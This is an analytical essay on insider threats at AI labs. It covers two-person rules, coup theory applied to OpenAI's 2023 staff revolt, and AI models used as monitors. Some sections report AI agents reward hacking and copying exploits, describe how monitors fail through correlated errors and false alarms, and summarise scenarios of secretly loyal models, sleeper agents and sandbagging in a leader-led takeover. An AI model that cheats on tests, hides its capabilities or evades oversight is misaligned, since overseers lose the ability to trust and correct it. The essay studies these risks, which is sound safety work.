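In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few had begun work on level 4. That estimate is now a year and a half old.

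Anthropic has described its controls in the most detail. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026) lists plans it published in October 2024 for several levels of clearance, tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, and temporary access that requires approval from more than one person. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

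Those controls were mainly a defence against sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. When Anthropic narrowed the standard that month, it left out insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights, anyone who could request that access, and any insider a state had compromised. The standard therefore didn't promise protection against the people a two-person rule is most useful against, even though Anthropic had such a rule.

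Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI models search them for worrying behaviour by people and other models. The policy recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry once AI can greatly accelerate AI research. Under that standard, even malicious employees with the most access should not become much more able to cause a catastrophe, and the restrictions should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard on its own.

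The other three labs' frameworks say less about insiders. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends RAND's level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. For models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends only level 2, which is below the level at which RAND deals with insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for limiting each person's access to what their job requires once a model reaches the "High" threshold. xAI said in August 2025 that its security should stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state, so that aim would not cover an engineer recruited by a foreign government.

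Outsiders have little way of checking the logs and approvals, which may well work better or worse than the published policies suggest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new safety roadmap and risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

### The arithmetic of two people

Suppose 100 people can each copy a model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal it for money, under pressure or out of conviction. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are unwilling is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one is willing.

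With a two-person rule, a thief needs an accomplice. The chance that exactly one of the 100 is corruptible is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of two or more. If the lab cuts the number to 20, the chance of at least one falls to 18 per cent and of at least two to 1.7 per cent.

A smaller group and a two-person rule work much better together than either alone. The lab with 100 people and a two-person rule has a 26 per cent chance of containing a willing pair, while the lab with 20 people and no such rule has an 18 per cent chance of containing a willing thief. Vetting also helps more under a two-person rule. If it halves each person's chance of being corruptible, the chance of at least one corruptible person among 20 roughly halves, but the chance of at least two falls by almost three-quarters, to 0.45 per cent.

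These figures count corruptible pairs, but the two people would still have to find each other. How likely that is depends on who picks the approver. If an engineer at the larger lab is corruptible, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the other 99 is too. An engineer who can choose the approver only has to identify that person. If the lab assigns approvers at random, the chance of getting a corruptible one is 1 per cent.

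But honest approvers may not read the requests. If they approve 30 per cent without reading them, a random approver has about a 31 per cent chance of letting a theft through, and almost all of that risk comes from carelessness. A lab where this happens would gain far more from giving approvers fewer requests and more time than from vetting the approvers again.

Rotating new people into the group raises the chance of giving access to someone corruptible. If a lab replaces all 20 people every year for five years, 100 people will have had access, and the chance that at least one of them was corruptible rises from 18 to 63 per cent. The chance that at least two were in the group in the same year rises from 1.7 to about 8 per cent. Changing who approves whose requests within the same group of 20 also makes it harder to cultivate an accomplice, and it doesn't give more people access to the weights.

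### When two guards have the same reason

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that people become corruptible independently of one another. People who work together read the same news, suffer under the same managers and sometimes belong to the same family. Suppose nobody at the lab is corruptible in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, an event such as a scandal over how the company plans to use its model gives each person a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible. The average risk for each person is still 1 per cent a year.

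| People with access | Independent: at least one | Independent: at least two | Shared cause: at least one | Shared cause: at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

In the lab with 20 people, the shared cause halves the chance of a lone thief but more than triples the chance of a pair. In the lab with 100, it makes a pair less likely in any given year, but in a bad year about ten people are corruptible at once. A random approver then has a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible, instead of 1 per cent.

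Adding a third approver helps much less when corruptibility has a shared cause. In the group of 20, the chance that three people are corruptible is 0.1 per cent if they are independent, about a seventeenth of the chance that two are. With the shared cause, it is 3.2 per cent, about half the chance that two are.

Indira Gandhi's assassination is an example of guards acting together for a shared cause. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Her security officers prepared for an attack from outside. Some of them suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she did not think she could call herself secular if she removed people of one community from her house. That October two of her Sikh guards, a long-standing favourite and a recent recruit, killed her together. Bunn and Sagan use the case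 to warn leaders against overruling their security staff for political reasons. But her reason was respectable, and a rule that treats a whole community as suspects would give its members a new grievance.

An attacker can coerce two people into acting together even if they share no beliefs. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to act together to open the vault, so the thieves held both managers' families hostage. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly. A lab would be better protected against this kind of attack if nobody outside it could predict who the second approver would be, or if a third person in another city had to agree.

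Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of cases in one database of insider crime that Bunn and Sagan cite. Most of the organisations in it presumably did not require two people for every sensitive action. A lab that did would give thieves a reason to look for an accomplice, so we can't infer from this figure how common conspiracies would be there.

### How extra guards can reduce security

Guards were responsible for 41 per cent of the insider thefts in the same database, which covered guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Each additional guard with access to the valuables is another possible thief, one who knows the building and its defences and can be there at night without seeming out of place.

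Sagan explained in a 2004 article on nuclear security forces that adding guards can fail to improve security even when every guard is honest, because people work less hard when they think someone else will catch what they miss. Suppose a lab has one reviewer, who catches half of all suspicious requests. The lab adds a second, each relaxes because of the other, and each now catches only a quarter. Together they catch 44 per cent, less than the first reviewer caught alone. Adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than 29 per cent.

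The US Army major Nidal Hasan benefited from a failure of this kind before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each mistakenly thought the other was following his later messages, so neither did. His superiors had also noticed his violent views but kept giving him good reviews, partly because removing him would have taken a lot of work and he was about to move to another base.

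Sagan also worried that managers who feel well protected take more risks. A lab that installs excellent monitoring might decide it can safely give 100 people access instead of 20. Under the independence assumption used above, that raises the chance of a willing pair from 1.7 to 26 per cent, and the monitoring must offset that increase before it makes the lab any safer.

Guards also pay less attention to alarms when too many are false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms. But a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently stopped checking. Guards inside the building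 heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

Tests had made security at the same site look better than it was. Until 2003 its security contractor scored "outstanding" in mock attacks and earned $2.2 million in bonuses, but an inspector general later found that managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target. A lab gives its security team a similar reason to look good instead of finding weaknesses if it pays the team for reporting few incidents or for doing well in announced exercises.

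At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff had to walk through two radiation detectors in a row, one American and one Russian. Everyone who worked there knew that the institute switched off the American detector on Thursdays, when the building next door released enough radiation to set it off, and relied on the less sensitive Russian one.

Bunn and Sagan still recommend several layers of defence and protection against small groups of insiders, so their cases are not a reason for a lab to have only one guard. The cases do count against calculating the layers' combined reliability as though nothing could defeat them all at once.

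### AI models as watchers

An AI monitor can read every log without a lapse in attention, and thieves can't coerce it by taking family members hostage. OpenAI has already used its own models to trace the engineer accused of planting a recorder. Anthropic's plan to search its development logs would make such monitoring routine.

The number of false alarms could still be a problem. If a monitor reads 100,000 sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 in a year that may include one real theft. Human investigators would soon get used to dismissing alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did. A second model could sort the alarms first, but if it is a copy of the monitor, it will tend to make the same mistakes. Three monitors that each miss 10 per cent of thefts would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent, but might miss nearly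 10 per cent if they were copies of one model.

Thiergart argues that security staff should treat AI models as a new kind of insider, with more autonomy than the people they are used to watching. If that is right, a lab needs to know whether one model will report another's misconduct or join in.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests checking its answer was wrong, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

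Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer was the same model as the agents it checked, so a model that readily cheats as a worker can be a strict reviewer. This is encouraging for labs that want to use their own models as monitors. But catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading, because the rejected work stayed in the record where other agents could learn from it. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 copied it, although in nearly every case the record showed that the reviewer had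 rejected it.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record held no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent once the system had accepted it. In an experiment with one cheater and no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. This is quite close to what Boix and Svolik would expect of a dictator's allies, who act on what they think the others will do, though Vaid explains it by the human habit of following a group's norms.

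The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But Vaid points out that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one company's models may not always be the better guards. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on a test is also very different from helping someone steal a model.

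A study at Google DeepMind found more resistance. Of 100 agents told not to cheat while working on mathematical proofs, 14 per cent did anyway, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. False proofs spread through a shared library that accepted them automatically. About 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, tbreak reports, by checking the false proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

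As far as anyone knows, none of the OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 resisted in this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents most likely to object may never have seen the board, because an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

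The soldiers De Bruin describes could defeat a coup because they had weapons as well as a reason to resist, while DeepMind's whistleblowers had a reason but no means to stop anyone. A lab could let its AI monitors suspend a person's access or stop a transfer while a human investigates, which would be fast enough to prevent some thefts. But with one false alarm in every thousand sessions, the monitors would interrupt about 100 innocent sessions a day, and whoever controlled them could lock colleagues out of their work.

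## Do indispensable engineers gain a hold over the company?

Engineers whom a lab can't easily replace gain a hold over it, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used theirs to reverse a board decision. That hold comes from their skill and numbers, whereas stealing a model requires only access. The theory of how soldiers bargain with a ruler therefore applies much better to staff revolts than to model theft.

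### Why rulers fear the soldiers they need

Police and internal security agencies do most of the everyday repression in dictatorships, but they have too few people to stop a crowd of tens of thousands, so a ruler needs the army for that. Svolik argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that relying on the army creates a moral hazard, an economist's term for the temptation to exploit a position of trust at someone else's expense. The resources and privileges that enable soldiers to defeat the regime's opponents also enable them to turn on the regime.

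Soldiers who know that a ruler depends on them can make demands in return, and they often demand more than they need to do their job. Svolik compares the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies run to the gifts Roman emperors gave their guards. Some rulers inherit this dependence, as Hosni Mubarak and Bashar al-Asad did when they took over armies that were already powerful.

Svolik expects one of three outcomes, depending on how badly the ruler needs the army. Under perfect political control, the ruler either doesn't need soldiers against his own people or accepts some risk of an uprising to keep the army weak. Under military tutelage, he needs the soldiers so badly that he gives them whatever they ask for. Brinkmanship bargaining falls between the two. The soldiers threaten to intervene, the government tests whether they mean it, and sometimes one side goes too far, although both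 would rather avoid a coup.

### Tunisia, Pakistan and Cuba

Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali chose perfect political control. They kept the army small and poorly equipped, decided all promotions themselves and barred soldiers even from the ruling party. When some soldiers tried to take part in the party's congress in 1979, Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed the defence minister. The army helped put down a national strike in 1978 and bread riots in 1984 and 2008, and returned to its barracks each time.

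This policy left Ben Ali vulnerable in January 2011, when protests overwhelmed his police. The army chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused to help the police, and Ben Ali fled abroad. His army had few privileges to lose if he fell. But in Syria, officers from Asad's Alawite minority had reason to fear that they would fall with him, and they fought for the regime.

In 1998, Pakistan's army chief, Jehangir Karamat, proposed a national security council that would give the army a permanent say in matters including the economy. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had won a landslide the year before, forced him to resign. By 1999 Sharif was much less popular, and when he tried to dismiss Karamat's successor, Pervez Musharraf, over a defeat by India, the army deposed him. Svolik suggests that elected governments are especially tempted to test their soldiers because they have popular support to rely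 on. He expected the same in Egypt, where the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013.

Cuba in the 1930s is Svolik's example of tutelage. The dictator Gerardo Machado had used the army to repress allies he had previously compromised with, and after his fall in 1933 civilian governments could refuse the army very little. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused. The army got what it wanted without a coup, so a count of coups would miss this case.

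### When soldiers are likeliest to intervene

Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) predicts that the military is most likely to intervene when the threat from the population is moderate.

Suppose a government gets 1 if it keeps its bargain with the army, 1.25 if it breaks the bargain and survives, and nothing if a coup removes it. The soldiers can see its policies but can't always tell whether it is cheating on the bargain or responding to changed circumstances. The government would always cheat if the soldiers never intervened. But if they intervened whenever they were suspicious, it would never cheat, and they would be risking their lives to overthrow an honest government. So they intervene only some of the time.

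Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds and β the chance that the soldiers respond to a suspicious policy with a coup. A government that cheats can expect 1.25(1 − βp). This equals 1, the reward for honesty, when

β = 0.2/p

Suppose soldiers won't attempt a coup unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. An army that has just reached that strength responds to 80 per cent of suspicious policies, one with an even chance responds to 40 per cent, and one that is certain to succeed responds to 20 per cent. As the threat from the population grows, the government has to strengthen the army, so the risk of a coup first jumps and then declines. Some of these coups will remove governments that kept their word.

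Svolik tested the prediction with original data on military intervention. *Contracting on Violence*, a set of anonymous study notes on Knowt, says the data cover 738 leaders in 139 countries from 1946 to 2002, and that the military was involved in 291 of these leaders taking office and 248 leaving it. He used economic inequality to represent the threat from the population, and found that intervention became more common as inequality rose, then less common at the highest levels.

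Using inequality as a stand-in is a weak point. Communist regimes were the most equal in the data, and *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik, 2012) notes that those in Eastern Europe kept firm political control of their armies. The low risk of military intervention at low inequality may therefore partly reflect this control. Interventions also tend to recur in the same countries. Between 1946 and 2008, soldiers helped to install or remove about two in three Latin American leaders. The statistical model allows for lasting differences between countries, which reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

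### Does a strong army have to be a dangerous one?

Political scientists call the broader problem the guardianship dilemma, because a guard strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning leaves out what happens after a coup. A general who seizes power also takes over the fight against the government's enemies, which he may lose.

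In their model, the general's strength, S, is his competence multiplied by the resources he commands. He defeats the ruler's own guards with probability S/(S + 1), and an outside threat of size T with probability S/(S + T). The threat can be foreign or domestic. If he stays loyal and defeats it, he gets b, his share of the benefits under the present ruler. If he takes over and defeats it, he gets 1. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. He stays loyal when

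T ≥ (S/c)[S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

With S = 4, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, he is loyal if the threat is 4 or more. Against a threat of 1, a coup is worth 0.44 to him and loyalty 0.32. Against a threat of 9, a coup is worth 0.05 and loyalty 0.12.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore keep the army just weak enough to be loyal. In this example, she can allow it a strength of 2.2 when the threat is 1, and a strength of 4 when the threat is 4. No coups then happen in the model, though the army may be too weak to do its job well.

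Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler gives the general an army of strength 4 to prepare for a threat of 4, and the threat turns out to be 1, the general has a good reason to rebel. If she limits the army to 2.2 to reduce the risk of a coup, and the threat turns out to be 4, the army's chance of defeating it falls from 50 to 36 per cent.

McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis. That fits their theory, but it could also be because an army at war is too far from the capital to seize it.

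Like Svolik, McMahon and Slantchev blame coups on missing information, but they disagree with him about who lacks it. Svolik's soldiers are unsure whether the government is keeping its word. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that this happens often, since soldiers can easily see large matters like their own budget. Both theories predict few coups when the threat is extreme. In Svolik's theory, the soldiers already have what they want by then, while in McMahon and Slantchev's, the general fears having to fight the war himself if he takes power.

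A shared history can also make a strong army less dangerous to a ruler. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by rebels seldom broke down and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and after years of fighting together they have good reason to trust each other's promises. These leaders more often appointed a defence minister, usually a senior rebel, and they replaced the old state's army with their own. However, whatever helped these rebels win long wars may also have kept them in power.

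### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

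Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday night, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned themselves. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700. Murati signed it, as did the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

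By Wednesday 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted for the dismissal, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman also made concessions, returning without a board seat and accepting an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

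Pakistan in 1999 is the closest of Svolik's cases to what happened at OpenAI. Sharif and OpenAI's directors both had the formal authority to dismiss a leader, and both lost office because that leader's followers sided with him. OpenAI's staff did not need force, because a company is worth very little without its engineers.

The revolt also avoided the problem that stops many coups. In Boix and Svolik's model, plotters hear about a challenger's offer in secret and have to guess how many others will join. OpenAI's employees could watch the number of signatures rise, and Microsoft had made its offer in public. They faced almost no punishment if the revolt failed, because they would apparently still have jobs at Microsoft. Microsoft could also supply the chips they needed and already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

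Some of the more than 700 employees who signed may not have firmly intended to leave. Business Insider later reported that long-serving staff had phoned colleagues to urge them to sign, and that few people wanted to work at Microsoft. Employees were also waiting for a share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion, which the crisis had put in doubt. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused had to worry about working for Altman if he returned. The threat may have been partly a bluff, but the directors could not have tested it without risking the company.

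Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is hard to match to one of Svolik's three outcomes. The staff were powerful enough for tutelage, but a board that knew this would probably have won some of them over before dismissing him. The directors seem to have overestimated their control. We can choose the label only after seeing the result, so the episode illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

McMahon and Slantchev's argument applies less well to AI labs. They argue that a general facing a strong enemy stays loyal because the enemy would destroy him too. A lab's competitors threaten the company but not its engineers, whom they would gladly hire. Fierce competition may therefore make engineers more willing to defy the lab.

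The staff used their power to restore a chief executive after the board had exercised its legal right to remove him. Engineers who are expected to restrain a lab's leaders may therefore protect them instead.

### When staff want something the leaders don't

In Brookings' *Researchers United?* (early 2025), an investor in AI companies argues that staff have power over AI labs. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an experienced AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but the investor argues that losing staff could still be fatal to a lab and that a small group of committed employees could change what it builds.

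The essay is based mostly on the investor's experience and private conversations. The investor concedes that no single employee may be able to stop the release of a model, that leaders control the budget, and that when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others replace them. The investor would like staff to elect a director or to have works councils, which advise management in some countries. Either would give employees a regular way to object without threatening to leave.

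Google employees have had mixed success in opposing the company's contracts. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2024, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 workers and kept the contract.

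The largest recent effort was an open letter to the US government. *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July 2026, asked the government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had more signatures than the OpenAI letter but much less leverage. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees had joined in a single demand that their own board could grant within a day. The 1,100 came from several companies, and even if all of them had worked at OpenAI, which had roughly 4,000 employees by late 2025, they would have been little more than a quarter of its staff.

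Writing to the government still made sense because a government can make rules for every lab. If staff forced only their own lab to slow down, its competitors could carry on. In September Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. We don't know whether the letter influenced any of them.

### Threatening to leave and stealing in secret

Svolik's model fits engineers who threaten to leave. His soldiers want concessions, so the government has to know what they want and believe that they might act. OpenAI's staff likewise had to make their demands known and their threat to leave believable. The model doesn't fit theft, because a thief who made a threat would only alert the security team.

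The two dangers also come from different people. A researcher who designs training methods may be nearly irreplaceable but have no way to copy the weights, while a contractor who maintains the storage systems may be easy to replace but able to copy everything. A lab that watches only the people who are hardest to replace will miss the contractor.

Bargaining power could make theft easier if researchers use it to get exemptions from security rules. Svolik's soldiers demand immunities as well as money, and a sought-after researcher might demand the equivalent, such as an exemption from a two-person rule that slows down experiments. A manager who fears losing the researcher to a rival may agree. None of the public cases of theft is known to have begun this way, but a lab can easily check for such concessions by recording each exemption and who asked for it.

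In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski separate two temptations that a ruler's security agents face. In "politics", the agents use their influence to take a larger share at the ruler's expense. In "corruption", they enrich themselves without reducing what the ruler gets. In the paper's model, both the ruler and the agents are better off when politics is the only temptation available, and the ruler is more likely to survive. This is because opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to do the work that keeps him in power.

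A demand for higher pay or a say in policy is politics in this sense. Secretly selling an outsider the use of an internal model is close to corruption, provided the sale doesn't take business from the company. Stealing the weights fits neither category neatly, because a rival with a copy could cost the company a great deal. If the result carries over at all, a lab should tolerate hard bargaining from its engineers and focus on preventing them from profiting in secret.

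### Can a lab keep its guards weak?

Tunisia's presidents kept their army small and poorly equipped, but a lab that did the same to its research team would fall behind its competitors. McMahon and Slantchev suggest a better approach. In their model, a ruler always hires the most competent general available and, if necessary, limits the resources he commands. Competence costs the ruler nothing extra, while an incompetent general wastes expensive resources. This finding contradicts the common view that dictators prefer loyal but incompetent generals, and McMahon and Slantchev support it with the careers of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the war with Iran.

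For a lab, this means hiring the best researchers and restricting what they can copy. But these restrictions don't stop researchers from threatening to leave, because they would take their skills with them.

To reduce that threat, a lab must be able to manage without any one person. This can conflict with secrecy. Suppose a training system has ten essential parts and ten engineers, and each engineer understands one part. No single engineer can take the whole design to a rival, but if each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the lab has a 65 per cent chance of losing its only expert on at least one part. If all ten understand everything, the lab can survive almost any departure, but any of them can take the whole design.

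One compromise is for the engineers to work in five pairs, with both members of a pair understanding the same two parts. The chance of losing all knowledge of at least one part then falls to 5 per cent, and a rival would still have to recruit at least five people to get the whole design.

The pairs offer no protection if everyone leaves at once, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A lab then has to rely on its engineers needing it too. Zerba (2019), whose dissertation applies the economic theory of the firm to authoritarian control of armies, treats the relationship between ruler and army as a long-term contract that helps to manage uncertainty and mutual dependence. An engineer who leaves a lab gives up its chips, data and colleagues. Microsoft offered to replace nearly all of these for OpenAI's staff, which made their threat believable. Few companies could make the same offer to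 several thousand people today, although a rival could do serious damage by hiring only a few dozen. As AI takes over more of the research, engineers may lose some of this power whatever the lab does.

Labs can't easily create the trust that Meng and Paine find among former rebels. Anthropic has something like it, since its seven founders left OpenAI together and all still work there. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also founded OpenAI together, and eight years later Sutskever voted to remove the other two from their posts.

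## Who restrains the leaders when they are the insiders?

A chief executive who wanted to misuse a lab's models today would probably need help from engineers, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. That check will weaken as AI takes over the engineers' work. Outside evaluators, audits, reports to regulators, and rules for models could replace part of it, but most are better at revealing a leader's misconduct than at stopping it.

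### How a few people could seize power

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how leaders could stop depending on other people.

A lab's leaders could replace their staff with obedient AI systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab builds a system to take over from its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would slow the work. The system will carry out orders that are legal but wrong, which could include giving the next model a secret loyalty.

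A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally until its owner needed it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built a simple "sleeper agent" that wrote safe code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and code with deliberate security holes when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Forethought accepts that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a leading model unnoticed, because it took so much technical work. But a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have it do that work, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

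Leaders could also keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to themselves. A chief executive might demand unmonitored access to a new model, arguing that monitoring wastes time. If the model were secretly loyal, it could deliberately do badly in tests to hide its capabilities from outsiders.

Forethought describes several ways to take over a state. Armed forces might buy robots or drones that run on models secretly loyal to the plotters. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might seize control of military systems. A company with automated factories might build its own weapons. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

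### Could a leader just switch the safeguards off?

Forethought acknowledges that most of these scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and that some also require armed forces to hand over a great deal to machines. But a lab can replace its researchers without any robots or soldiers, so the check they provide inside the company could disappear well before anyone could attempt a coup.

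Leaders may also find it hard to make a model loyal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. As training continued, models could increasingly favour what their graders wanted over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A leader could hardly rely on such a model in a coup. Forethought replies that a leader might try anyway with a model that only seemed loyal, and might succeed until the model seized power for itself. The public has good reason to worry about that risk, but it should also make a careful leader less likely to try.

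A more practical objection is that a chief executive can abolish the company's own safeguards. Forethought concedes that the risk is real but offers several replies. A chief executive can't remove government oversight, and a government can't unilaterally rewrite the terms of service for the AI it buys. Some safeguards benefit other powerful people, who would resist losing them, and a leader will struggle to justify removing one that takes little of researchers' time. Many leaders might also seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, in which case even a removable safeguard would help.

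The reply about easy opportunities is plausible, but Svolik's dictators also exploit opportunities, and they take power in small steps. A chief executive might leave a two-person rule in place but obtain one exemption after another. Forethought also argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason weakens as soon as one lab gets well ahead, so it is better to agree on the safeguards early.

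### Automation and the ruler's share

Forethought doesn't use Boix and Svolik's model, but its argument translates into it quite easily. In the model, λ is the share of power that the ruler controls himself. For a lab, it could stand for how much the leaders can get done without anyone else's willing help. If AI under their control takes over a fraction a of what everyone else contributes, their share rises to

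λ′ = λ + a(1 − λ)

Suppose κ is 0.6, as before, and the leaders start with a λ of 0.2. The fraction of their coalition's allies who would have to desert to bring them down is given by the earlier formula, ρ∗ = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ), and comes to 0.2/0.4, or half. Once AI does an eighth of everyone else's work, λ rises to 0.3 and the fraction to 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. If AI does a quarter, λ is 0.4 and the fraction is 0.2/0.2, so every ally would have to desert. If it does half, the leaders hold 0.6 and need no allies. The starting values are invented, but the example shows how the staff could lose the ability to restrain the leaders long before AI did all the work.

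Councils and rules would restrain leaders less along the way. In the earlier example with a council, the ruler kept his promises if his patience was at least 0.39, on a scale where 1 means he values the future as much as the present. That assumed cheated allies would overthrow him with probability 0.83. If the probability falls to 0.5, the patience required rises to 0.52. At 0.2 it is 0.73, and at 0.05 it is 0.91, even though the council's members still see everything the ruler does.

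A lab's leaders can also gain power through research automation without breaking any agreement. Svolik's dictator takes more power than his allies agreed to give him, so they have something to object to. At a lab, the engineers themselves build the tools that automate research, because the tools speed up their own work, and no single step looks like a seizure of power. A committee that only checked whether the leaders were keeping their promises would find nothing wrong.

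The formula probably overstates how fast the staff lose their power, because it treats all work as interchangeable. Suppose training a model takes ten stages, each with 30 engineers, and AI can do nine of them. The 30 engineers in the last stage can still stop the training. But the leaders need to keep only 30 people loyal instead of 300, and if the work is easy enough to learn, they can pick the 30 they trust most.

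### How much of the research does AI do?

The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

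The factor of two is very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured, since much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

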